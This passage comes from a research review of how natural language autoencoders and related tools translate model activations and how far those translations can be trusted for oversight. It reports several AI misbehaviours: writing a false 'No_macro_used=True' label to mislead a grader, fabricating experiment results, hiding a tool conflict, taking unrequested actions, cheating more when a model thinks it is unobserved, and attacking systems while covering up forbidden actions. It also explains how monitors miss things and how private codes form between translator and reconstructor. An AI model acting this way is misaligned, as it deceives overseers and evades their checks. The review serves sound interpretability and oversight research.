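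One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiments provides some evidence that words in the NLA's descriptions keep their ordinary meanings. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. If the translator and reconstructor had been using "mouse" to mean something else, this edit should not have pushed the model towards mice. The experiment covers only a few common words.

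Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably lead to steganography, though they have not observed it in their runs with a warm start.

A description can also pass information to the reconstructor without changing what any word means. If the translator quotes the input, the reconstructor can process the quotation much as the target model processed the original. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev notes that in the extreme case a translator could reproduce the whole prompt. Reconstruction would then be easy, but the reader would learn nothing new.

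Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs sometimes quote sentences, but their descriptions are too short to repeat the long texts used in training. Bazzani and Mossing found much more quoting when they gave a translator the activations for 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions repeated 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. So quoting alone could account for much of the score, although the translator did not do noticeably worse on other tests.

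### Reversing one claim at a time

Hiskias Dingeto uses a more suitable test for the "mirror" code in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. It changes one claim *c* in a description *z* to a false alternative, or to a different one if the claim was already false, and leaves everything else alone. The claim is *grounded* if this lowers the reconstruction score *r* by more than a threshold *τ*:

*r(z) − r(z with c changed) > τ*

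Here *r* is a rescaled cosine, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A claim is grounded if the reconstruction depends on it, whether or not the claim is true. A claim that is grounded but false is a sign of a private code.

Each edit has to change a single claim and nothing else, but only 68.4% of the edits written by one judge model did so. Most of the bad edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims appear about seven times as likely to be grounded. Dingeto therefore used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

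The first audit covered 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's descriptions had a high average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold *τ* of 0.05. That share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The 2% is a lower bound because the reconstruction can depend on a claim too weakly for the test to detect. As a check, Dingeto added candidate topics to the descriptions and ranked them by their effect on the score. This ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main audit missed a similar proportion, the true figure would still be only 7 or 8%.

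A low figure counts against a private code, since the reconstruction would have to depend on the coded words. Dingeto attributes the problem to missing detail instead. Linear probes could recover specific facts from a single activation with an accuracy of only about 6% after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. If an activation doesn't contain a person's name, the translator can't report it and may simply invent one. (A linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form.)

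The results of further edits fit this explanation. Paraphrasing the descriptions kept 89% of the score, while masking their content words kept 4%. The content words together convey the subject, but few individual details matter.

### Codes in a synthetic setting

Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template, so that the truth would be known exactly. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, all picked at random from short lists. The activations came from a point after the object but before the activity, so they could not contain information about the activity or the ending. An NLA then learned to describe the activations, starting with supervised training on descriptions of whole stories.

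In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The description scored 0.94, but most of it was wrong:

| Part of the story | Truth | Description | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint", but hardly at all on "Mia", which was true. The activation held no information about paint, so "paint" can't have been a misreading of it. The translator and the reconstructor were apparently using that word to carry something else.

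Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, three on these stories and two on a similar set about a marketplace. For the affected parts of the template, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had not trained on the pair's descriptions. In the lantern example, such a reconstructor would turn "mirror" into an activation that encodes a mirror, which is no closer to the original than an activation for any other wrong object, so changing the word would no longer matter. This happened in the stories and the marketplace. For the parts of the template with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

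True claims remained grounded with the new reconstructor, so it was not simply worse at its job. Failure to learn the pair's sentence structure alone doesn't explain the results either, because a replacement trained on differently worded descriptions gave nearly the same results, as long as it shared the words for names, places and objects.

### Why the results differ

The synthetic experiments show that ordinary training for reconstruction can produce codes that read as fluent English, but not that large NLAs have such codes. The template probably made codes more likely, because it required the translator to give five specific answers, two of which it had no way of knowing. The words for those two answers were free to carry other information, and almost nothing else in the sentence could vary. A translator that writes several paragraphs can convey the same information by describing the subject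 in general terms.

Dingeto also trained an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small open model, using ordinary text but a fixed template for the descriptions. With *τ* at 0.02, 48% of the words it reported were grounded, but only 6% were true. This pattern can therefore occur without synthetic text, and the result fits the idea that a rigid template encourages it. Grounding alone doesn't prove that the words are private to the translator and reconstructor, because showing that requires testing with a different reconstructor.

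Large NLAs also write many specific details that they have no basis for, and those words could carry a private code. So far, the claim-by-claim audit suggests that the reconstruction seldom depends on such details, at least in one Qwen model. The evidence for the Claude NLAs comes mainly from paraphrasing and translation, which could miss a code that consistently uses words to mean something other than their usual meaning.

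Changing the reconstructor would test for private codes more directly. In the synthetic setting, a new reconstructor could learn from descriptions known to be true, but no such descriptions exist for Claude's activations. A developer could instead pair the translator from one training run with the reconstructor from another. Two runs would be unlikely to develop the same arbitrary code, although they might share one that began in the same warm start.

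### Training the target model to be readable

Some remedies did not work. Dingeto tried rewarding the released Qwen translator for grounded claims. The reward rose, mostly because the translator merged and rearranged its sentences, but the audit found no increase in grounded claims. In the synthetic setting, Dingeto also trained the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions. This erased from the activations whatever the descriptions had left out, and even newly trained probes could no longer detect it.

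Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a judge model that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used it throughout training, the translator made fewer false claims, largely by becoming vague. Using it only for the last 50 steps substantially improved accuracy with a much smaller increase in vagueness. But the judge ignored claims about the language model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so this reward would do little against a private code hidden in those claims.

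Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, leaves the translator's training alone and changes the target model. Developers choose some content that should remain readable, such as the object in a story. They attach small linear classifiers to one of the target model's layers and train the model and the classifiers together to minimise

*L = L_LM + w · L_content*

*L_LM* is the usual loss for predicting text, *L_content* is the classifiers' error in reading the chosen content, and *w* is the weight on *L_content*. The classifiers read activations directly, so there is no intermediate text in which a code could form. After training, Dingeto discards the classifiers and tests readability with newly trained probes, in case the model and the original classifiers have adapted to each other.

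In the synthetic setting, the new probes read the chosen content perfectly. New NLAs, trained in the standard way on these target models, described it correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. The NLAs still made up the activities and endings, but the reconstruction no longer depended on them. Prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

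The results for Pythia-160M were more mixed. The chosen content was mainly whether each of 64 common content words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The measured drop in log-probability was 0.010 nats, or about 1% less probability, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the drop was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or 13 to 18% less probability.

At this scale, RECAP is better at making the model readable to a probe than at making its translator truthful. An NLA trained on the 64-word version reported true words 44% of the time, up from 6%. But 78% of its words were grounded, so many of the words the reconstruction depended on were still false. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap between what probes could read and what the translator wrote.

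Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that best preserved the reconstruction score. These replacements avoided about 87% of the drop in score that random false words caused. A probe still ranked words that were present above the false ones 95% of the time on the RECAP model, but on the ordinary model it did so only 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

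RECAP has to remain part of training. When Dingeto fine-tuned the Pythia model without the classifiers, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the extra loss every tenth step preserved much of it. The model also doesn't necessarily use the readable content, since altering the activations barely changed its behaviour.

The protection covers only content that developers choose in advance. For words outside the chosen 64, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. Developers also need correct labels for the content they choose. They can generate these labels automatically for the words in a text, but not for a model's intentions.

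## Checking a translation against independent evidence

Nobody has the labels needed to train a model to make its intentions readable, so an overseer needs other evidence to check a translator's claim that a model expects no review or suspects it is being tested. That evidence helps only if it could have come out differently had the claim been false.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two monitoring tools each miss 20% of the cases in which a model is hiding something. If the misses are independent, both tools miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the tools tend to miss the same cases, the figure is higher. For two checks with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the share of cases that both miss is

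*m² + ρm(1 − m)*.

At a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 percentage points, so both tools miss the same 12%. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same 20%, and the second tool catches nothing that the first misses.

Researchers have measured such correlations for judge models, though apparently not for translators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their mistakes. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

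*n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*,

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. With this correlation, no number of extra judges could raise it above 5.

More accurate judges weren't more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar errors. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer, but in Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models. Pairing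 a frontier judge with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

Two judges that differed only in their random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge would.

Šekrst and Geld describe an older case in which observers agreed but were not independent. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed that it could. The horse failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know. It had been responding to the questioner's posture. A larger commission would have agreed with the first one, because its members would have given the horse the same cues.

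Translators share several such sources of error. An NLA's translator and most activation oracles start as copies of the target model, so two of them may draw on the same knowledge and make the same guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the warm-start text for Anthropic's NLAs, and the experiments with false warm starts in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* suggest that this could give them a lasting shared bias. Question-answering decoders are often trained on the same LatentQA data. If one judge model scores both readings, its mistakes affect both.

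However, the formula counts cases where both checks are wrong, and two translators writing freely can be wrong in different ways. If they agree on an unusual detail that neither could have guessed from the input, they probably didn't agree by coincidence. But if they agree that someone called Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, they may just have made the same guess from the name.

### Reading the activation again

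The table orders the available checks from least to most independent:

| Check | What it still shares with the first translation |
|---|---|
| The same translator, sampled again or used on nearby tokens | The network and all its habits |
| A second translator with another seed, warm start or base model | The training method, and whatever the developer kept the same |
| A different translation method | The activations, and often the base model and the judge |
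| A probe, sparse autoencoder, Jacobian lens or attribution graph | The activations, and possibly biases in the examples used to build it |
| An intervention on the target model | The hypothesis, and sometimes the vector used to test it |
| Training data and other facts outside the model | The hypothesis |

This is only a rule of thumb, because a probe built from badly chosen examples can share more errors with a translation than a carefully chosen second translator does.

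Sampling again removes random slips, as it did in Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, but not a mistake that the translator makes every time.

Reading nearby tokens is a slightly better check than rereading the same token, because the translator gets different activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description also appeared in the earlier tokens' descriptions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. However, the experiment covered only claims about the input text. Wrong guesses can also recur, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same context.

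Where a claim appears can also be informative. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* includes transcripts in which an attacker has planted an instruction in the data a model is processing. Descriptions about an attack were 13 to 66 times more common at tokens inside the planted instruction than outside it. A translator that mentioned attacks at random would not produce this pattern, but one that had only recovered the input text might.

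The NLA's own reconstructor is a convenient check, but Denamganaï's test with altered claims suggests it is a weak one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* swaps in an independent reconstructor, which can expose a private code between the translator and its original reconstructor.

### Using a second translator or another method

A translator built from a different model has different stored knowledge, but using one requires converting the activations first. One researcher fitted a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, using 1,000 sentences. The researcher then took 45 directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Qwen and generated two descriptions of each, one with Qwen's NLA and one, after conversion, with Gemma's NLA. On a scale of textual similarity, the two descriptions of a direction were 0.16 more similar to each other than to descriptions of other directions.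 The difference was 0.21 when the researcher mixed in an average Gemma activation.

The themes usually matched, but details differed. For example, a direction about preparing food was described as being about preparing mushrooms. Without the Qwen description, a reader would have had no reason to doubt that detail. Both NLAs also came from Anthropic's release, so they shared a training method and probably a warm-start author.

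*Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows a similar limit when one translator reads several model families. The shared translator captured the gist of a text about as well as a translator from the target's own family, but was almost always worse at specific facts. When translators from two families disagree about a name, the conversion may be the cause, so that disagreement is weaker evidence than agreement on a theme.

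Different methods can disagree even when they read the same model. Bai's *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* compared self-explanation, an activation oracle and an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, using 200 prompts from each of three benchmarks to test whether each method showed that the model recognised an evaluation. Self-explanation showed the most awareness, while the oracle and the NLA mostly stayed below 5%. In tests of other models with released oracles, the oracle showed more awareness than self-explanation on Qwen3-8B but less on Gemma 2 9B.

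In one case the oracle's output cited "the structured format and specific layer mention" as suggesting a controlled environment. The target's input did not mention a layer. The phrase described the oracle's own prompt, which contained a layer number and a row of question marks. An overseer who saw only the oracle's verdict could have counted it as support for an NLA that mentioned testing.

Bai also tested what each method could predict about stories that Qwen was about to write. The NLA's descriptions contained no answer to more than 95% of the benchmark questions. A judge model found that 39.2% of the predictions they did contain did not match the story. When Bai turned those same predictions into questions, the trained oracle's answers matched the story 27.3% of the time, and those from trained self-explanation matched 47.7% of the time. None of the methods had originally been designed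 for these open-ended creative tasks, so the results are weak evidence of overall accuracy. But they show that one method's failure to mention a topic is poor evidence against another method's claim about it.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that, for models fine-tuned to give bad advice, NLAs did better than a method that used only the models' outputs but worse than the best tools for comparing two versions of a model. An auditor who has both versions should probably use one of those tools as the second check.

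### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe outputs only a score, so it can't invent a story. It can also find information that a description omits, as in Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. But a probe learns from examples, which can mislead it in the same way they mislead a translator.

This has happened with evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train such a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the opening lines of a dialogue test stood in for evaluations with a casual layout. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluations:

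| Prompts | Usual training | Training with layout and purpose separated |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue test | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise a layout. If a translator also wrote "evaluation" for every multiple-choice question, the two would agree almost perfectly, and both would be wrong about the rewritten requests. The second probe did far better, but its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise those datasets. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds that two probes for the same concept can point in quite different directions if researchers word the prompts differently. Averaging over several wordings helps with this, but adding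 more test items does not.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also simpler than translators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between SAE features and NLA descriptions, but they had trouble quantifying this agreement because the descriptions made more specific claims than the features could support. A feature for "examinations" is consistent with the claim that a model suspects a safety test, but also with many other claims. The feature's name may be wrong too. Šekrst and Geld point out that a name can predict the feature's activity well even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside the real cause.

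A missing SAE feature is weak evidence against a translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on the same kind of general text, at the same layer of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits biases in reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits but none for reward-model bias itself. The NLA's translations mentioned that concept and sometimes even the fictional Oxford study that had introduced it in training. The researchers knew that these translations were correct.

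### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces words without a second network to write them. It is based on how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the activations at the last layer. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes this effect. The researchers averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

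*J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]*, with *t′ ≥ t*

Here *h_ℓ,t* is the activation at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *h_final,t′* is the last-layer activation at the same token or a later one. To read an activation *h*, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output steps:

*p = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))*

The function *norm* rescales the vector, and *W* is the same output matrix as in the logit lens. The formula produces a ranked list of words. Without *J_ℓ*, it would essentially be the logit lens.

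When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional". Removing the representations for those words could make the model behave maliciously when it had not before, and this change in behaviour is better evidence for the translation than the words alone.

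The lens uses a fixed matrix, which can add much less unsupported content than a language model can, so a match between the lens and a translation is stronger evidence than a match between two translators. But the basic lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it shows only single tokens, not how they relate. "Fake" near the top of the list could mean that the model represents its own situation as fake, or that its input is about a fake document.

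The invited outside review, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, calls the lens limited but useful, mainly for suggesting hypotheses in audits. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight the clusters, mostly by discarding the noisy ones. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens and still uses only one matrix per layer.

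### A wrong tool result and an attribution graph

Anthropic used several of these checks in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a user asked an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

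To check this account, they used an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while Opus was reading the problem. At the final answer, Opus drew on both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but more on the earlier result. The graph therefore supports the claim that Opus had computed its own answer in advance. It does not test whether Opus intended to deceive. The conclusion that it did not rests on the lack of any mention of deception in the earlier NLA descriptions, which can omit something that matters.

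Attribution graphs can also be wrong, because researchers often build them on a replacement model, which imitates the original but has parts that people can inspect. Šekrst and Geld note that two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so a graph might describe only the replacement. Researchers can reduce this risk by intervening on the original model. In one such test, they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Each graph also takes a lot of human work, so researchers can't produce one for every suspicious transcript.

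### Editing a description and steering the model

An NLA can turn a hypothesis into an intervention. The researchers edit a description *z*, use the reconstructor *R* to turn both versions into activations, and take the difference:

*Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z)*

They then add this direction to the target model's activation at one token, with a strength *α*:

*h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖*

In the couplet experiment on Opus 4.6, the steering worked about half the time. Strengths of 0.5 or more removed "rabbit" from the endings, but some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation, instead of adding a direction to it, had no effect on Opus 4.6. Replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The partial failure on Opus could therefore be due to the choice of layer,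 a poor reconstruction or a plan spread over several tokens.

Another weakness of the rhyme test is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the new direction might make "mouse" more likely in any context. The experiment with rewards for even numbers avoids this problem because the researchers changed only words such as "rewarded" to "penalized". They averaged the directions from five descriptions at one token of the instructions. Odd answers became more common than with a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

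But the share of even answers changed with the size of the promised reward and other small details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the experiment appears not to replicate on the public interface, so outside researchers may be unable to repeat it.

Both tests also depend on the NLA's own reconstructor to produce the direction. The intervention is therefore not independent of the NLA, even though the outcome is measured in the target model's behaviour. A stronger test would be to build the direction without the NLA, for example from activations on prompts that do and don't mention a penalty, and check whether it has the same effect.

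### Replies in Russian and the training data

Anthropic's best-supported case, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to English prompts, ended with evidence from outside the model. In one example, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

They then searched the descriptions for five transcripts, each switching to a different language: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the eventual language appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The translator was therefore not mentioning foreign languages at random.

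The researchers suspected, and then found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The NLA had no role in creating that data, so errors in the NLA can't explain the match. The finding supports the general account that the model had learned to guess at a user's "real" language, but it does not confirm every statement in the NLA's descriptions.

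Facts that researchers plant in a model provide similar evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports secret-word experiments with identical text, in which descriptions named another model's word at no more than 2.8% of positions, far less often than they named the model's own word. An auditor of a commercial model has no record of planted facts to check against. Šekrst and Geld object that Anthropic's advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and verify them elsewhere is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can look up training data or steer a model towards another rhyme, but there is no record of a hidden objective outside the model.

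### Validating a measure without knowing the truth

Nobody can directly observe how strongly a model believes it is being tested, but researchers can change conditions that should raise or lower that belief and see whether a measurement of it changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.6.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activations. A judge model checked each description for evaluation awareness. If it found any in at least one of the 50, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. A second judge looked for evaluation awareness stated in the model's own text.

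The first comparison was between evaluations and real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's outputs never mentioned any awareness of being evaluated.

In the second manipulation, the researchers steered the model with vectors made by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt saying that the model was being tested. They added or subtracted these vectors at every layer. On all six evaluations, adding them raised measured awareness and subtracting them lowered it. In the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a chemistry question with four options into a message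 from someone who had just run a measurement in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

All three results went in the predicted direction, though they might not have, but they have different weaknesses. The control sample is small. A count of 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Counting a transcript because of one description also magnifies the effect of rare mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

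The steering result is partly circular. The researchers added a "testing" vector to the layer that the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described that vector. The result shows that the NLA can detect such a state, but not that the state was present in unsteered transcripts.

Šekrst and Geld raise the more serious objection that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark layout would respond to the same manipulations as a belief about being tested. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness make this plausible, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a coding benchmark. However, a model that recognises a benchmark by name may well also represent that it is being tested. Devbunova's design could help separate the two if evaluations were rewritten as ordinary requests and ordinary requests as benchmark questions. If measured awareness rose when ordinary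 requests were rewritten this way, the NLA would be responding at least partly to layout.

The method also missed awareness that the model had stated. In the blackmail test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The NLA measure detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test. Sampling explains part of this gap. If a model voices its suspicion in 40 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage about 60% of the time. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the statement didn't mention a test.

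Better sampling could fix the first problem, but it would not fix the second. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that describing only 5% of tokens, chosen by their place in the chat format, kept nearly all of the success rate on three of four datasets. Because the second problem would remain, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare conditions, and a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

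### A procedure for checking a claim

An overseer with a suspicious translation could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the exact claim, and decide whether it is about the input, the content of an activation or the cause of an action. Check claims about the input against the transcript.
2. Give the same text to a model without the activations. As Li and colleagues showed, it may reach the same conclusion, in which case the translation has added little.
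3. Sample the translator again and read other tokens, choosing them before looking at any descriptions. Drop details that don't recur.
4. Choose a second method that differs in base model, training examples and judge. Test it on planted cases first to find out how often it misses this kind of claim.
5. If the claim is about a cause, change the relevant state or the prompt and measure what the target model does. Include a random change of the same size.
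6. Look for a record outside the model, such as training data, that would exist only if the claim were true.

Steps 4 to 6 should start with a prediction of what would count against the claim. Otherwise, almost any result can seem to fit a description several paragraphs long.

When methods disagree, taking a majority vote is a mistake, because three translators with the same base model may provide little more evidence than one. Bai suggests three explanations for disagreement. The methods may read different stages of the same computation, they may reflect different mechanisms behind the same behaviour, or some of the text may have little to do with the computation. An overseer can test the first explanation by applying all the methods to the same layer and tokens. If they still disagree, planted cases can show which method detects the property in question.

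A method's failure to find a state is almost no evidence that the state is absent, unless the method has found similar states that were planted as a test. The same is true of an intervention that has no effect. Replacing the activation failed to change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but steering at the same token sometimes changed it, so the failure alone would have been a poor reason to reject the claim about "rabbit".

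If the result of a well-tested intervention contradicts a causal claim, the overseer should give that result more weight than any number of matching descriptions. If no available check could have shown the claim to be false, the overseer should record it as an untested hypothesis, even if many translators produce the same claim.

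## What happens when safety decisions rest on translated activations

An auditor can record a claim as an untested hypothesis, but a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Anthropic appears to have gone furthest in using translated activations for such decisions. It used them in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and in several later audits, and production monitors now use them too. Other evidence also supported most of its published conclusions. The claims with the least support are about what a model believed or intended.

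### Who reads the translations

In the earlier audits, researchers read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) themselves. By September 2026, language models were doing the first round of reading.

| Audit | Readout | Who or what read it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, replies in Russian | NLA | Researchers | Faulty training examples |
| Opus 4.6, misreported tool result | NLA | Researchers | An attribution graph, but only for how the model got its answer |
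| Mythos Preview, hidden macro | NLA | Researchers | The script, but only for what the model did |
| Mythos 5.1, flagged transcripts | NLA | A Claude-based investigator, then people | The transcripts |
| Mythos 5.2, behavioural audit | Interpretability tools, probably including an NLA | An investigator, then a judge model | Behavioural tests by outsiders |

In the Mythos Preview case, the model had to complete a training task without using macros, which are stored shortcuts for longer code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The script alone proves that the model broke the rule and that the label was false. The motive comes from the NLA's descriptions, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted to mean that the model was reasoning about a grader and saw the label as a way to mislead it.

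The label is some evidence for that motive, since it had little other use. But a model might also write it without representing a grader, because similar labels had earned rewards before. The researchers did use steering to test a simpler kind of grader awareness on Opus 4.6, in the experiment with rewards for even numbers.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic automated most of the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a process that the company had also used for Claude Opus 5:

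1. Behavioural monitoring flags transcripts that look concerning.
2. A Claude-based investigator reads them with the help of an NLA, looking for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote or did.
3. Claude groups the findings into patterns, and a five-point rating records how much the readouts reveal about the model's motives.
4. People review the patterns.

In one chat, a model that had no way to run code rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The transcript alone shows that there were no runs. The NLA described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary", which suggests that the model knew this. If so, the claim was a lie and not a mistake, and the two might need different fixes. However, the description doesn't prove that the target model knew, because the NLA could have recovered enough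 of the transcript to infer that there were no runs, as any reader could.

Translations can also count in a model's favour. In another pattern, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for, while its activations apparently represented the user as having approved it. If that reading is right, the model misunderstood its instructions rather than knowingly ignoring them. Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns it listed indicated a significant misalignment concern. A false translation could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

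### Behavioural evidence about evaluation awareness

The process for Mythos 5.2 ended with a score for evaluation awareness. In the audit, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, which is meant to indicate that the awareness shaped a choice. A readout can suggest that causal link, but confirming it would take an intervention. Confirming every case could take many interventions, since the equivalent audit of Mythos 5.1 ran to about 4,100 investigations.

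Researchers can check without a translator whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes one outside attempt, which used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

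This supports the general idea that the newer model acts on signs of testing. It also suggests the direction of the effect, which cheema had complained was missing, because a test the model recognises may understate how often it cheats. But the result comes from one unusual task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also told the model it was in a test, whereas the 43% is meant to include cases where the model worked this out itself.

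OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they tested did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

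If this holds more widely, a score for awareness alone misses the model's most important belief, which is about what the test is meant to detect. Unlike a probe trained to separate tests from real use, a translator could in principle describe that belief, but NLAs often get such specific details wrong.

### Incidents, monitors and release decisions

Anthropic has also investigated incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Logs can show which computer an agent broke into, but not whether the agent believed the computer was part of a simulation, which affects what the developer should change. The interpretability team contributed to assessments of several cybersecurity incidents and of one incident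 during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, but it is unclear how much the conclusions depended on translated text.

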